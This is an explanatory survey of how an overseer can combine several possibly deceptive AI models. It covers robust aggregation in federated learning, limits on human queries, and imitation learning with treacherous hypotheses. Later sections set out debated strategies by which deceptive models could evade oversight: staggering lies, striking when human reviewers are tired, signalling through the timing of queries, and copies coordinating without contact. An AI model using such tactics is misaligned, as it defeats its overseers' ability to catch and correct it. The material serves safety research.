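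Researchers are still finding faults in the rules. Karimireddy and colleagues recommended centered clipping, which starts from an estimate, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far any one update can move it. It reached 91.5% in their copying test, far better than Krum. But *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that centered clipping can fail when honest participants' data differ a lot and many participants are hostile, and proposes a replacement that works with only an estimate of the number of hostile participants.

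### Small biases repeated over many rounds

Honest updates also vary from round to round, because each participant computes them from a random sample of its data. A hostile participant can hide a small bias within this noise. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) found that such biases got past all the defences of the time. When a fifth of the participants were hostile, the attack cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. It could also plant a back door without reducing the model's accuracy, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

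*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that this weakness affects every rule that ignores who sent which update in earlier rounds, including all four rules above. Suppose dishonest participants send a few updates each round that are skewed in the same direction. The server could receive the same updates if everyone were honest and any participant occasionally drew an unusual sample. It should discount the skewed updates if they are dishonest and count them if they are honest, but without the history it can't tell which they are, so it must sometimes be wrong, however many rounds it runs.

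One remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its own recent updates, called momentum. Suppose that honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a hostile participant adds a bias of 0.5. In a single round, the noise hides the bias. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the noise to about 0.1 but leaves the bias at 0.5, which is now five standard deviations. The server can then apply a robust rule to the averages.

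Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum works if the honest participants have similar data, their noise is independent, the aggregation rule is robust enough, and the same participants are hostile throughout. Momentum doesn't remove lasting differences between honest participants, because those differences don't average out over time.

### Participants that switch between honest and hostile

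The assumption that the same participants stay hostile does not fit deceptive models well, because they by definition behave honestly until they benefit from doing otherwise. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different participants can be hostile in every round, no method can reach the best model. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) studied how much of this switching a server can tolerate.

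Averaging over many rounds is risky when participants can switch from honest to hostile behavior, because the average mixes a participant's earlier honest updates with its current hostile ones. For a run of T rounds, the standard momentum method averages over roughly √T rounds, or 100 if T is 10,000. Dorfman and colleagues use a much shorter window, which grows only with the logarithm of T. The server usually combines a few samples from each participant, but occasionally it uses many more to correct the bias that the small samples leave. An extra filter discards the correction when it looks too large to come from the noise in honest participants' updates.

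The method learns almost as fast as it would without switching if switches occur in at most about √T of the T rounds and hostile participants are always a minority. With more switching, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds with switches, so the guarantee still has some value as long as those rounds are a shrinking fraction of the total. The proof also assumes that all participants draw on the same data and that noise from honest participants has a fixed maximum.

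This is encouraging for training but less helpful to an overseer, because the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds. One bad update among 10,000 does little damage because later updates correct it. But if an overseer acts on one bad answer about whether a chemical plant is safe, the harm may be impossible to undo.

### What a little trusted data adds

All the rules so far compare participants only with one another, so a hostile majority defeats them. A server with some data of its own has another source of evidence.

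In Cao and colleagues' method, FLTrust, the server collects a small dataset that it knows to be clean, often with fewer than 100 examples. In each round, it computes its own update from this data and uses it as a reference:

1. It measures the angle between each participant's update and its own. The cosine of that angle is the participant's trust score, and negative scores count as zero.
2. It rescales every update to the same length as its own, so nobody gains influence by sending huge numbers.
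3. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

FLTrust gives an update at 60 degrees to the server's own update a weight of 0.5, and gives no weight to one that points the opposite way. In one test on handwritten digits, the trained model misclassified 4% of images even when 60% of the participants were hostile and had tailored their attack to FLTrust, which was as good as ordinary averaging with no attack. In the same setting, an attack designed for Krum raised the error rate of a model trained with Krum from 10% to 90%.

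Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that holds for any number of hostile participants. But the proof assumes that the training problem is simpler than those neural networks pose, and that the clean data comes from the same source as the participants' data. The limit grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to clean examples. For a model with millions of parameters and a hundred clean examples, this gives little assurance, so the case for FLTrust rests mainly on the experiments, which are from 2020 and used small models.

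#### A short list of candidates

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied what a server can learn when most of its data is hostile and none of it is trusted. The server can't give one right answer, but it can sometimes give a short list that contains a nearly right one. They call this list-decodable learning.

Suppose that 20 of 100 estimates are honest and lie close together. The other 80 can form at most four separate groups that are as large and as tight, so a list of five candidates is enough to include the honest group. Hostile estimates that mix with the honest group can't move it far, and smaller groups don't qualify. Real algorithms use the same idea but have to handle overlapping groups in thousands of dimensions.

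The learner can then use a little trusted data to pick the right candidate, a combination Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. The number of trusted data points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each doubling of the list adds the same small number of points.

The earlier algorithms kept the list short but guaranteed only a rough answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can contain a much more accurate one, at least when the honest data follow a standard bell curve in every direction. If a share α of the data is honest and the best candidate must be within ε of the truth, the necessary length of the list is about

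$$\exp\left(C\,\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

for some constant C. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but accuracy is expensive. If this formula gives a list of 100 candidates, halving the permitted error raises it to 100 million. The number of trusted points needed to choose from the list rises by a factor of only 16.

This is impressive when there are thousands of estimates, as in a large crowdsourced dataset. It does not help an overseer who has five models, only one of them honest, because the short list would contain the same five answers the overseer already has.

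### Which results apply to models' answers

These theorems hold for numbers from any source, so an overseer can use the same rules on risk scores, forecasts or estimates of how good an answer is. But the experiments involved updates to small models, so we can't infer from them how widely AI models' scores differ or how a deceptive model would choose a score.

For a single score, robust averaging often amounts to voting. Suppose five models rate the danger of running a program from 0 to 100, and the overseer runs it if the median is below 50. The median is below 50 exactly when at least three of the five scores are, so this is a majority vote. Running the program only if the highest score is below 50 requires unanimity. The thresholds for voting and the choice between safety and liveness therefore still apply.

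As in the agreement theorems, "honest" here describes any participant that follows the procedure, so even the average of the honest participants may be wrong. If four well-meaning models overlook a flaw and score a program 5, while a fifth notices it and scores the program 95, the median is 5. A robust rule discards the warning as an outlier, just as it discards the rare digits. The median is therefore a poor way to detect dangers that only one model is likely to notice.

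The closest match to federated learning is probably the use of several AI models to score another model's answers during training. The scores serve as rewards, and there may be millions of them. A deceptive scorer could add a small bias to each, which a rule applied to each answer separately would miss. The overseer could track how far each scorer's scores usually are from the median. Some honest scorers are stricter than others, and the overseer could correct for that by subtracting each scorer's usual difference, much as Toso and colleagues give each participant a personal layer. But tracking usual differences wouldn't catch a scorer that was biased only on one rare kind of answer, such as code that disables monitoring.

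Answers that people have scored would help here too, as trusted data. However, FLTrust's server computes a reference for the same update it is judging, in the same round, and that is hard to reproduce. An overseer who tests scorers on 100 known answers learns only how they behave on those answers, and a deceptive scorer that recognises them can score them honestly. To get an equivalent reference for a new answer, the overseer would have to ask a person about that answer.

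Free text can't be averaged, since there is no program halfway between two programs. Consensus sampling is possible because it uses the probabilities that models give to whole texts, which are numbers. Krum could also work in principle, because it returns one of its inputs and needs only a measure of distance between them. But the usual measures compare wording or general meaning, so two programs that differ in a single line would count as close even if that line contained a back door.

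## Bounds on the number of human queries when deceptive models choose their moment

A human query gives the overseer the right answer and reveals which models answered wrongly. If the overseer removes those models, deceptive models can force only a limited number of queries, no matter how many questions there are or how carefully they choose when to lie.

To work out the limit, suppose that at least h of the n models are honest and that the overseer knows h. Suppose also that the honest models agree on every question and that the person's answers are always right. The overseer can then handle each question as follows:

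1. Sort the remaining models by their answers.
2. If only one answer has at least h supporters, act on it.
3. If two or more answers have at least h supporters each, make a human query and act on the person's answer.
4. In either case, remove every model that gave a different answer.

The right answer always has at least h supporters, because all h honest models give it and the overseer never removes an honest model. If only one answer has that many supporters, it must be right. The overseer has to query a human only when at least one wrong answer also has h or more supporters. Those supporters are all deceptive, and the overseer removes them after the query. The group starts with f deceptive models and each query removes at least h of them, so the overseer makes at most f/h queries, rounded down.

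For 100 models, the limit depends on the number of honest ones:

| Honest models | Deceptive models | Most queries, if the errors are staggered | Queries, if all the deceptive models give the same wrong answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 1 |

If most of the models are honest, no queries are needed, because two answers can't both have the support of more than half the models. With ten honest models and 90 deceptive ones, the deceptive models can force nine queries by splitting into nine groups of ten. The groups lie one at a time, each about a different question, while the other deceptive models answer correctly, so each query exposes only ten models. If all 90 lie about the same question, a single query exposes them all.

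Lying in smaller groups would backfire. If only nine models lie about a question, their answer has fewer than the required ten supporters, so the overseer ignores it and removes those models without asking a human.

No other rule can guarantee fewer queries without risking a wrong answer. By the two-worlds argument, the overseer can't tell whether ten models that contradict the other 90 are liars or the only honest ones. Abstaining would avoid a wrong answer, but the overseer would learn nothing from it, so the same ten models could keep blocking questions, as a deceptive model can in consensus sampling, until the overseer queried a human.

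The limit depends only on the ratio of deceptive to honest models, not on the size of the group or the number of questions. A group of 1,000 models with 100 honest ones therefore also needs at most nine queries, and a group of five with one honest member needs at most four, even if it answers a million questions. The number of human queries is therefore hardly an obstacle for small groups.

A bigger problem is that the limit assumes neither the person nor the honest models make mistakes. If the person gives one wrong answer, the overseer removes every honest model and keeps any deceptive models that gave the same answer. Mistakes by well-meaning models also lead to their removal, but more slowly. A model that errs on 1% of questions has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 questions, and one error is enough for the overseer to remove it. The overseer could allow some errors, but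 that lets deceptive models lie more often. If the overseer removes a model only after its fifth error, the limit with ten honest models rises from 9 queries to 45, and at least ten well-meaning models must still be right on each question.

### When the overseer can't afford enough queries

Suppose there are ten honest models and 90 deceptive ones, but the overseer can make only four queries. After four staggered lies, 60 models remain, 50 of them deceptive. The overseer can't then rely on a majority vote, because the 50 would win it. The deceptive models could also use up all four queries on trivial questions before lying about an important one.

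If doing nothing is harmless, the overseer can abstain on minor disputes and save the queries for major ones, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post by Michael Cohen, Paul Christiano imagined an overseer with a billion queries facing a billion deceptive models. He argued that the models could do at least as much harm as the billionth most harmful opportunity allows. In the smaller example, five groups could each choose a different one of the five most harmful opportunities, and the overseer could ask about only four.

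Choosing at random which questions to ask a human about would not help much. With four queries for eight opportunities to deceive, at least one opportunity has at most a 50% chance of being queried, and a group that lies on that one will succeed at least half the time.

Cohen replied that the overseer asks only after the models have disagreed, so it doesn't have to guess where the lies will be. A small query budget would therefore run out only if enough groups lied at different times. Whether they would is disputed, but an overseer who wants a guarantee has to allow for that possibility.

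### Fewer queries in exchange for mistakes

An overseer who can tolerate a few mistakes needs no queries. The halving method follows the majority of the remaining models and, whenever the majority is wrong, removes every model that voted with it, so each mistake removes at least half of the group. If at least one of the n models is always right, the method makes at most log₂ n mistakes, a standard result that *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) uses as a starting point. For 100 models, the limit is six mistakes. If ten of the 100 are honest, the limit is three, because after three mistakes at most 12 models remain and the honest ones are a majority.

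Six mistakes can be worse than 99 queries, because the deceptive models can choose when to cause them. Halving would defeat the nine staggered groups without making a mistake, because each group is outnumbered when it lies. But if all 90 deceptive models give the same wrong answer, halving follows them, and they can wait for the question on which a wrong answer does the most harm. If the overseer releases a dangerous AI system on their advice, removing them afterwards may be pointless. Halving also requires the overseer to find out which answers were wrong, and the overseer may never discover a well-hidden flaw.

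In learning theory, *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that must never give a wrong answer but may say "I don't know", after which it is told the right answer. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Every "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with 100 hypotheses says it at most 99 times. The learner follows the overseer's rule with h = 1, with hypotheses in place of models.

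A learner that must never make a mistake can have to say "I don't know" a very large number of times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an example in which a learner sees binary numbers of a fixed length and must say whether each is the one special number. If the learner is allowed one mistake, it can say "no" every time until it is wrong, and from then on it knows the number. If it is allowed none, it has to say "I don't know" to each new number, which may happen more than a million times with 20 digits. A hidden trigger in a model creates the same difficulty, because if only one input activates the trigger, the model's answers to all other inputs don't reveal it.

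Sayedi and colleagues also worked out how quickly the cost falls as the learner may make more mistakes. With k permitted mistakes and N hypotheses, the learner needs to say "I don't know" at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k + 1)) times. For 100 models and one permitted mistake, the method works like this:

- If at least ten models disagree with the majority, ask. This removes at least ten models, so it can't happen more than about ten times.
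- If fewer than ten disagree, follow the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than ten models remain, and the overseer can afford to ask about every later disagreement.

Permitting one mistake reduces the maximum number of queries from 99 to 20, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces it to about 14. For ordinary errors, that's a very good trade-off. But if 99 deceptive models lie together against one honest model, the overseer follows them without querying a human, so the deceptive models can choose which question the mistake falls on.

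An adversary may also be able to choose some of the questions. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner that receives ordinary questions mixed with questions inserted by an adversary. They count all the learner's mistakes, but count its abstentions only on ordinary questions. If the learner doesn't know what ordinary questions look like and the adversary fixes its questions in advance, the best balance for T questions is on the order of √(dT) mistakes and as many abstentions on ordinary questions, where d measures the complexity of the task. For a million questions and d = 1, that is about a thousand of each, ignoring constant factors.

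These figures don't limit the number of human queries. The learner isn't penalized for abstaining on the adversary's questions, but a person spends time on every query, whoever caused it. A thousand mistakes would also be too many if any one of them might be irreversible.

### Asking for help when one mistake can be fatal

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. Each action has some chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, so the agent has to keep the total risk low over the whole series, not just the average error rate.

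The first result is an impossibility theorem. If the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of situations as the series gets longer, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, the situations fall into many separate sections, and the right action in one section gives no clue to the right action in another, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

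Each guess may carry very little risk, but the risk can add up over many guesses. For example, suppose a million situations fall evenly into 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will make about 450,000 wrong choices. If each wrong choice adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

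Plaut and colleagues then show that two further assumptions make the problem solvable:

- The mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't fatal.
- An action that the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They call this local generalization.

The agent follows a standard learning method in familiar situations and asks the mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has asked about before. As it faces more situations, the share in which it asks for help and its extra risk compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

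However, they may fall very slowly. If a single number describes each situation, the formula gives about 100,000 queries for a million situations, ignoring constants and logarithms. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, it gives about 720,000. The same rough calculation puts the extra risk of catastrophe at about 1% with one number and about 50% with ten. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become both safe and self-sufficient, but this may take too long to be practical.

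Local generalization is also doubtful for the tasks where deception matters most, because a program with a back door can closely resemble a safe one. Without local generalization or a similar assumption, the agent may have to match the mentor every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that this can't be guaranteed with few queries, even for some simple families of mentors.

This theorem also assumes that the agent isn't penalized for how its actions affect which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its agent can do lasting damage to its own prospects and never restarts, but its average performance still approaches the mentor's while its queries become rarer. Vanessa Kosoy's earlier result in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covered only finitely many possible environments,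 each with finitely many states. Enough queries can cover every state in such an environment, but agents in the real world keep meeting new situations.

### Hypotheses with different weights

The overseer's rule counts models, but the same reasoning works for a single program that keeps many hypotheses about what a person would do. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, its plausibility before any evidence, and the weights sum to 1. Some hypotheses may be treacherous, meaning they predict the person correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some other aim. Cohen's post proposed that the program ask the person whenever plausible hypotheses disagree.

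Christiano responded with a hard case. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are right. Since one hypothesis disagrees with all the others on every decision, the program can't tell on which decision the majority is wrong. It can never safely ignore the lone hypothesis, so it has to query a human almost every time.

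If all N hypotheses have equal weight, the true one has a weight of 1/N, so the number of queries grows as one over the weight of the truth. One honest model and 99 deceptive ones would make 100 hypotheses. But realistic weights could be far smaller. A common way of assigning them halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. Christiano guessed that the true description of a person would have a weight below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion, which would make the number of queries absurdly large.

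Kosoy then sketched an algorithm that can need far fewer. It uses two numbers:

- **ε** is an upper limit on the total weight of all the treacherous, or malign, hypotheses.
- **δ** is a lower limit on the weight of the true hypothesis.

The algorithm discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. For each yes-or-no decision, it adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that favor each answer. It chooses the answer with more weight if the lead is greater than ε or if no remaining hypothesis favors the other answer. Otherwise it asks the person and discards every hypothesis that favored the wrong answer.

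A lead of more than ε is enough because the same side would still be ahead if the overseer removed every malign hypothesis.

Kosoy counts the queries in two stages. While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, the algorithm asks only when the sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times. Once the total weight falls to about ε, each query may remove only one hypothesis, but that hypothesis weighs at least δ, so there can be about ε/δ more queries. The total is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

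If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, this comes to about 17 queries, compared with about 1,000 in Christiano's hard case with the same weight on the truth. The improvement comes from assuming that malign hypotheses hold only a small part of the total weight. The logarithm covers hypotheses that are mistaken but don't time their errors to cause trouble. The ratio ε/δ, which is the weight of the deceivers divided by the weight of the truth, is the weighted version of f/h.

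The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The overseer knows suitable values for ε and δ.
- There are only two possible actions, and every hypothesis makes a definite prediction instead of giving a probability.
- A program that used only the hypotheses that aren't malign would be safe.
- Replacing a safe action with a query never makes it unsafe.

Kosoy thought the restriction to two actions and definite predictions was mostly a technical convenience. Christiano warned that the last assumption could fail if many AI systems stopped to ask at the same moment. He also pointed out that the program has to run all the plausible hypotheses, which could multiply the computation needed for an answer by about ε/δ. An overseer with 100 separate models likewise has to run all 100 on every question.

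Christiano agreed that the algorithm settled how many queries are needed when the person's behavior is predictable. The main disagreement was about the size of ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ queries. Under this weighting, the ratio would be that large if a malign hypothesis took 100 fewer bits to describe than the true one. Christiano thought that gap would be unsurprising if descriptions were a trillion bits long.

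Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be simpler than a treacherous one. A treacherous hypothesis has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the truth should be shorter than the whole. Christiano objected that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. This objection seems correct about programs in general, but it doesn't show that malign hypotheses are simpler. An overseer can't get a reliable value of ε/δ from either argument.

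### When people don't always give the same answer

All the query bounds so far assume that one wrong answer is enough to expose a model. That is reasonable if the question is whether a program contains a particular flaw. But people often act differently in similar circumstances, so a model that predicts a person's behavior may have to give probabilities. A single surprising choice by the person is then little evidence against the model.

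Suppose a manager approves 90% of a certain kind of request, and a deceptive hypothesis puts the figure at 80%. No single answer from the manager can rule out either figure. The manager typically has to answer about 125 requests before the evidence favors the true figure by 100 to 1. If the deceptive hypothesis puts the figure at 89%, that rises to about 8,800. A deceptive hypothesis can therefore remain plausible through many queries if its probabilities are only slightly wrong, much as hostile participants in federated learning can hide small biases in noise. Christiano expected the number of queries in such cases to grow as (ε/δ)² instead of ε/δ.

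Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the paper that the 2021 post announced, proved the first limits for this harder setting. Their program, the imitator, learns to act as a person would and updates the weight of each hypothesis after every query. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by their current weight and selects the top ones. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
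2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the top hypotheses gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

For example, if the two top hypotheses give "approve" probabilities of 90% and 30%, they give "refuse" 10% and 70%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it approves 30% of the time, refuses 10% of the time, and asks the person the other 60% of the time. Consensus sampling with a single safe model also uses the lowest probability any model gives, but it abstains where the imitator asks.

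The parameter α sets how unlikely a hypothesis must be before the imitator ignores it. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, because more hypotheses then have to agree before it acts alone.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays among the top hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.001, that probability is at least 90%. The bound holds because the true hypothesis rarely does badly for long against evidence that it correctly predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same argument to show that the true hypothesis's weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below a tenth of its starting value. In this example, a tenth of the starting value is 0.001, which is still enough to keep the true hypothesis among the top ones.

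The theorem on queries is much weaker. If θₜ is the probability that the imitator asks at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

With two actions, α = 0.001 and w = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 4.8 trillion, so the theorem doesn't rule out a query at every one of the first 4.8 trillion steps. Raising the chance of keeping the truth from 90% to 99% requires an α ten times smaller, which makes the right-hand side a thousand times larger.

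The formula also limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, not the number of queries. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking indefinitely. The theorem shows only that queries become rarer. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which uses the imitator to keep another AI agent's behavior close to a person's, acknowledges that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

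In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than the theorem requires. Cohen and colleagues imagined a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent chooses each feature at random with a probability that suits the client. A client who can tell that the recommendations don't fit will quit. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about the agent's probabilities, and α was 10⁻¹⁴.

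Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on queries for this simulation would be around 10⁵⁰. The clients wanted recommendations in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

But none of the half-million hypotheses was designed to behave well and then defect. Each gave the same probabilities throughout, so the imitator could use every query to learn which were wrong. The simulation therefore shows that the theorem's bound is far too high for ordinary uncertainty, but it doesn't test staggered errors.

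Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the person makes every decision. If half of the hypotheses make a confident wrong prediction of each decision, the weight of the true hypothesis nearly doubles each time, and ten decisions could raise it from one in a million to about one in a thousand. This works well against hypotheses that are often wrong. They admit that it works badly if the false hypotheses are wrong at different times, because each decision then eliminates only one of them.

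Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator, as long as the true hypothesis stays among the top ones. Ideally, this would cover disasters nobody thought to define. With the same α, w and two actions, however, the limit is uninformative even for a single step unless the person's chance of causing the disaster is below one in 10 to the power of several thousand. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether better limits are possible.

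A more recent design relies on the mentor less over time without requiring the agent to imitate anyone. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that seeks rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls below a threshold, and also at random moments so that the agent can learn the mentor's methods. By the millionth step, the probability that a random takeover begins has fallen to 1% per step.

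Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that it won't be the first to cause any event that a sufficiently simple program could recognise, so simple kinds of disaster can happen only if a mentor causes one first. The proof applies to an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly, and it assumes that the agent chooses its actions by this rule. An overseer who receives a language model with unknown aims can't assume that, so they still have to compare its answers with those of other models.

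## Arguments about how deceptive models would time their errors

Deceptive models can force the maximum of f/h human queries only by taking turns to lie. Whether they would is still a matter of argument, much of which took place in the 2021 discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen expected deceptive models to interfere with each other. Paul Christiano expected them to time their lies well, and Evan Hubinger thought they might cooperate.

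For 100 models, ten of them honest, the timing of errors determines whether one query is needed or nine. It matters far more for a program like Cohen's, which weighs a huge number of hypotheses about a person. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive hypotheses for every true one, exposing them one at a time takes about 10³⁰ queries, but about 100 are enough if half of the remaining ones lie at each opportunity.

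### Why a deceptive model might not take its turn

As long as the overseer consults the honest models, a lie either fails for lack of support or triggers a human query. In both cases, the overseer acts on the right answer and removes the liar. The lie uses up at most one query, which helps only the deceptive models that lie after the overseer's query budget runs out. Cohen therefore called spreading out the lies a public good among deceptive models. He compared the early liars to front-line soldiers who die so that those behind them can win, and asked which models would volunteer.

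Cohen expected many models to lie at the same time instead, because some moments offer far more influence than others. Each model would weigh the influence it could gain against the risk of exposure, but it would have no reason to care that lying at the same time as others lets the overseer use fewer queries. If there were 90 deceptive models and half of those remaining lied on each query, only about 11 would be left after three queries.

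Cohen also noted that models with different aims would have to tell different lies. This would help an overseer who ignores any answer with fewer than h supporters, because 90 models telling 90 different lies about one question wouldn't force any queries. But it wouldn't help with yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

Christiano replied that a competent model wouldn't lie when it expected the overseer to catch it. Suppose the best opportunity to lie is worth 100 to a model, but the overseer checks such questions 99% of the time. A lesser opportunity is worth 10, and the overseer checks it half the time. The expected gain is 1 from the first and 5 from the second, so the model should choose the second. If every model reasons this way, their lies are spread over many moments, even though none of them meant to help the others.

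Cohen answered that competition can wipe out every firm's profits even when each firm acts sensibly. Christiano thought this was a poor comparison, because the models have other opportunities. He thought they were more like firms that can choose among many countries to sell in and would avoid the crowded ones. Cohen accepted that the risk of exposure matters, but didn't think it was obvious that crowding increases it.

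Who is right seems to depend on how the overseer decides when to query. If every serious disagreement triggers a query, deceptive models can't avoid exposure by changing when they err. If the overseer rations queries, some moments are safer for them than others, and Christiano's argument works. If there are more deceptive groups than queries the overseer can make, some opportunity to err must go unchecked.

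An overseer able to make every query may therefore need to make very few, because selfish models would have no reason to lie. This works only if the models expect the overseer to keep asking. Cohen pointed out that they could learn this by observing when queries happen, and that a patient model could then only wait for the operators to quietly relax the rule.

This reasoning has a gap, because people make mistakes. In the discussion of his post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski worried that deceptive models could trigger queries when the person's answers were likely to be poor. If a tired person endorses a lie, the honest models are removed instead of the liar, so even a selfish model has a reason to lie when a query is certain. If the person is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of nine separate lies succeeds is about 9%, and higher if the models time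 them well.

Demski also worried that the timing of a query could carry a message to the outside world. Cohen replied that each model could send only one such message before being removed. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, so nine models could send about 180 bits in total. This seems less dangerous than the tired person.

### Coordination without contact

Hubinger doubted that competent models would fail to solve this coordination problem. Cohen replied that each model acts only once and has no contact with the others. If two models sacrifice themselves, a third that refuses benefits just as much. Such free riders must exist among the hypotheses, because we can write them down. A cooperative model would therefore have to help both cooperators and free riders. Cohen thought no sensible decision theory would recommend this.

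Hubinger answered that we can write down cooperative models too, and that these would eventually do better. Cohen disagreed, because free riders share the benefits without giving anything up. He compared them to people who eat the fruit on public trees before it is ripe, while more patient people wait and get nothing. He also thought that a built-in tendency to cooperate would make a hypothesis longer to describe and so reduce its weight.

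Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that deceptive models might sacrifice themselves for one another because they shared some aims. A deceptive model might rather let another take control than accept a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that people shut everything down. Cohen thought this would be rare, because a world arranged by one random deceptive model would probably be almost worthless to another.

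Cohen's replies are fairly persuasive for a program that considers every possible hypothesis, but less so for an ensemble of ten trained networks. We can specify a free rider, but the ensemble may not include one. Networks trained in similar ways may also have similar aims, and copies of one network would probably have the same aims, so a copy might lose nothing by sacrificing itself for another.

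Copies would still need some way to take turns. If they all reason identically, they will choose the same moment, and one query will expose them all. But language models choose their words partly at random, which could lead the copies to choose different moments. Suppose there are nine deceptive copies and one honest model, and each copy picks one of nine equally good moments at random. The chance that they all pick different moments is only 0.1%, but on average they will pick about six different moments and force about six queries. Copies can therefore get fairly close to the worst case without any contact. Agents that do have contact sometimes imitate one another's misconduct.

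### Waiting until nobody consults the honest model

Deceptive models could all answer correctly until the overseer stops consulting the honest model, and then all lie together, instead of lying in turn. Hubinger raised this possibility, and Cohen replied that it depends on α. In Cohen and colleagues' paper, α is the number that sets how unlikely a hypothesis must be before the imitator ignores it.

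While a deceptive hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one, the evidence supports them equally and the ratio of their weights stays the same, so delaying its errors doesn't make it more plausible than the truth. If α is small enough, the imitator will probably never stop consulting the true hypothesis. If α is too large, the imitator may ignore the true hypothesis almost from the start, in which case deceptive hypotheses won't need to delay their errors for long.

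Koen Holtman, another commenter, worked through a case with ten billion hypotheses of equal weight. One is true, and each of the others predicts the actions of an agent with its own aims. The person whom the machine imitates works alone with it and will smash it with a hammer if it misbehaves. All the false hypotheses therefore predict normal behavior until the person is distracted, and then they all predict actions that would kill the person, because that serves every agent's aims.

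When all the weights are equal, the imitator consults at most 1/α hypotheses:

- If α is 10⁻⁴, it consults 10,000 of the ten billion. The true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, so the machine almost certainly kills the person.
- If α is 10⁻¹¹, it consults all of them. The true hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and the machine asks the person what to do.

Holtman had expected this case to defeat the method but agreed that a small enough α prevents the disaster. However, the theorem's limit on queries grows with 1/α³, so lowering α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ multiplies the limit by 10²¹.

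Holtman also described what happens after the machine kills the person. Its later queries get no response, so it learns to do nothing, and its best explanation of the evidence is that the person always intended to die. By the theorem's standard, the imitation is then going well, even though the queries no longer offer protection because nobody is there to answer them.

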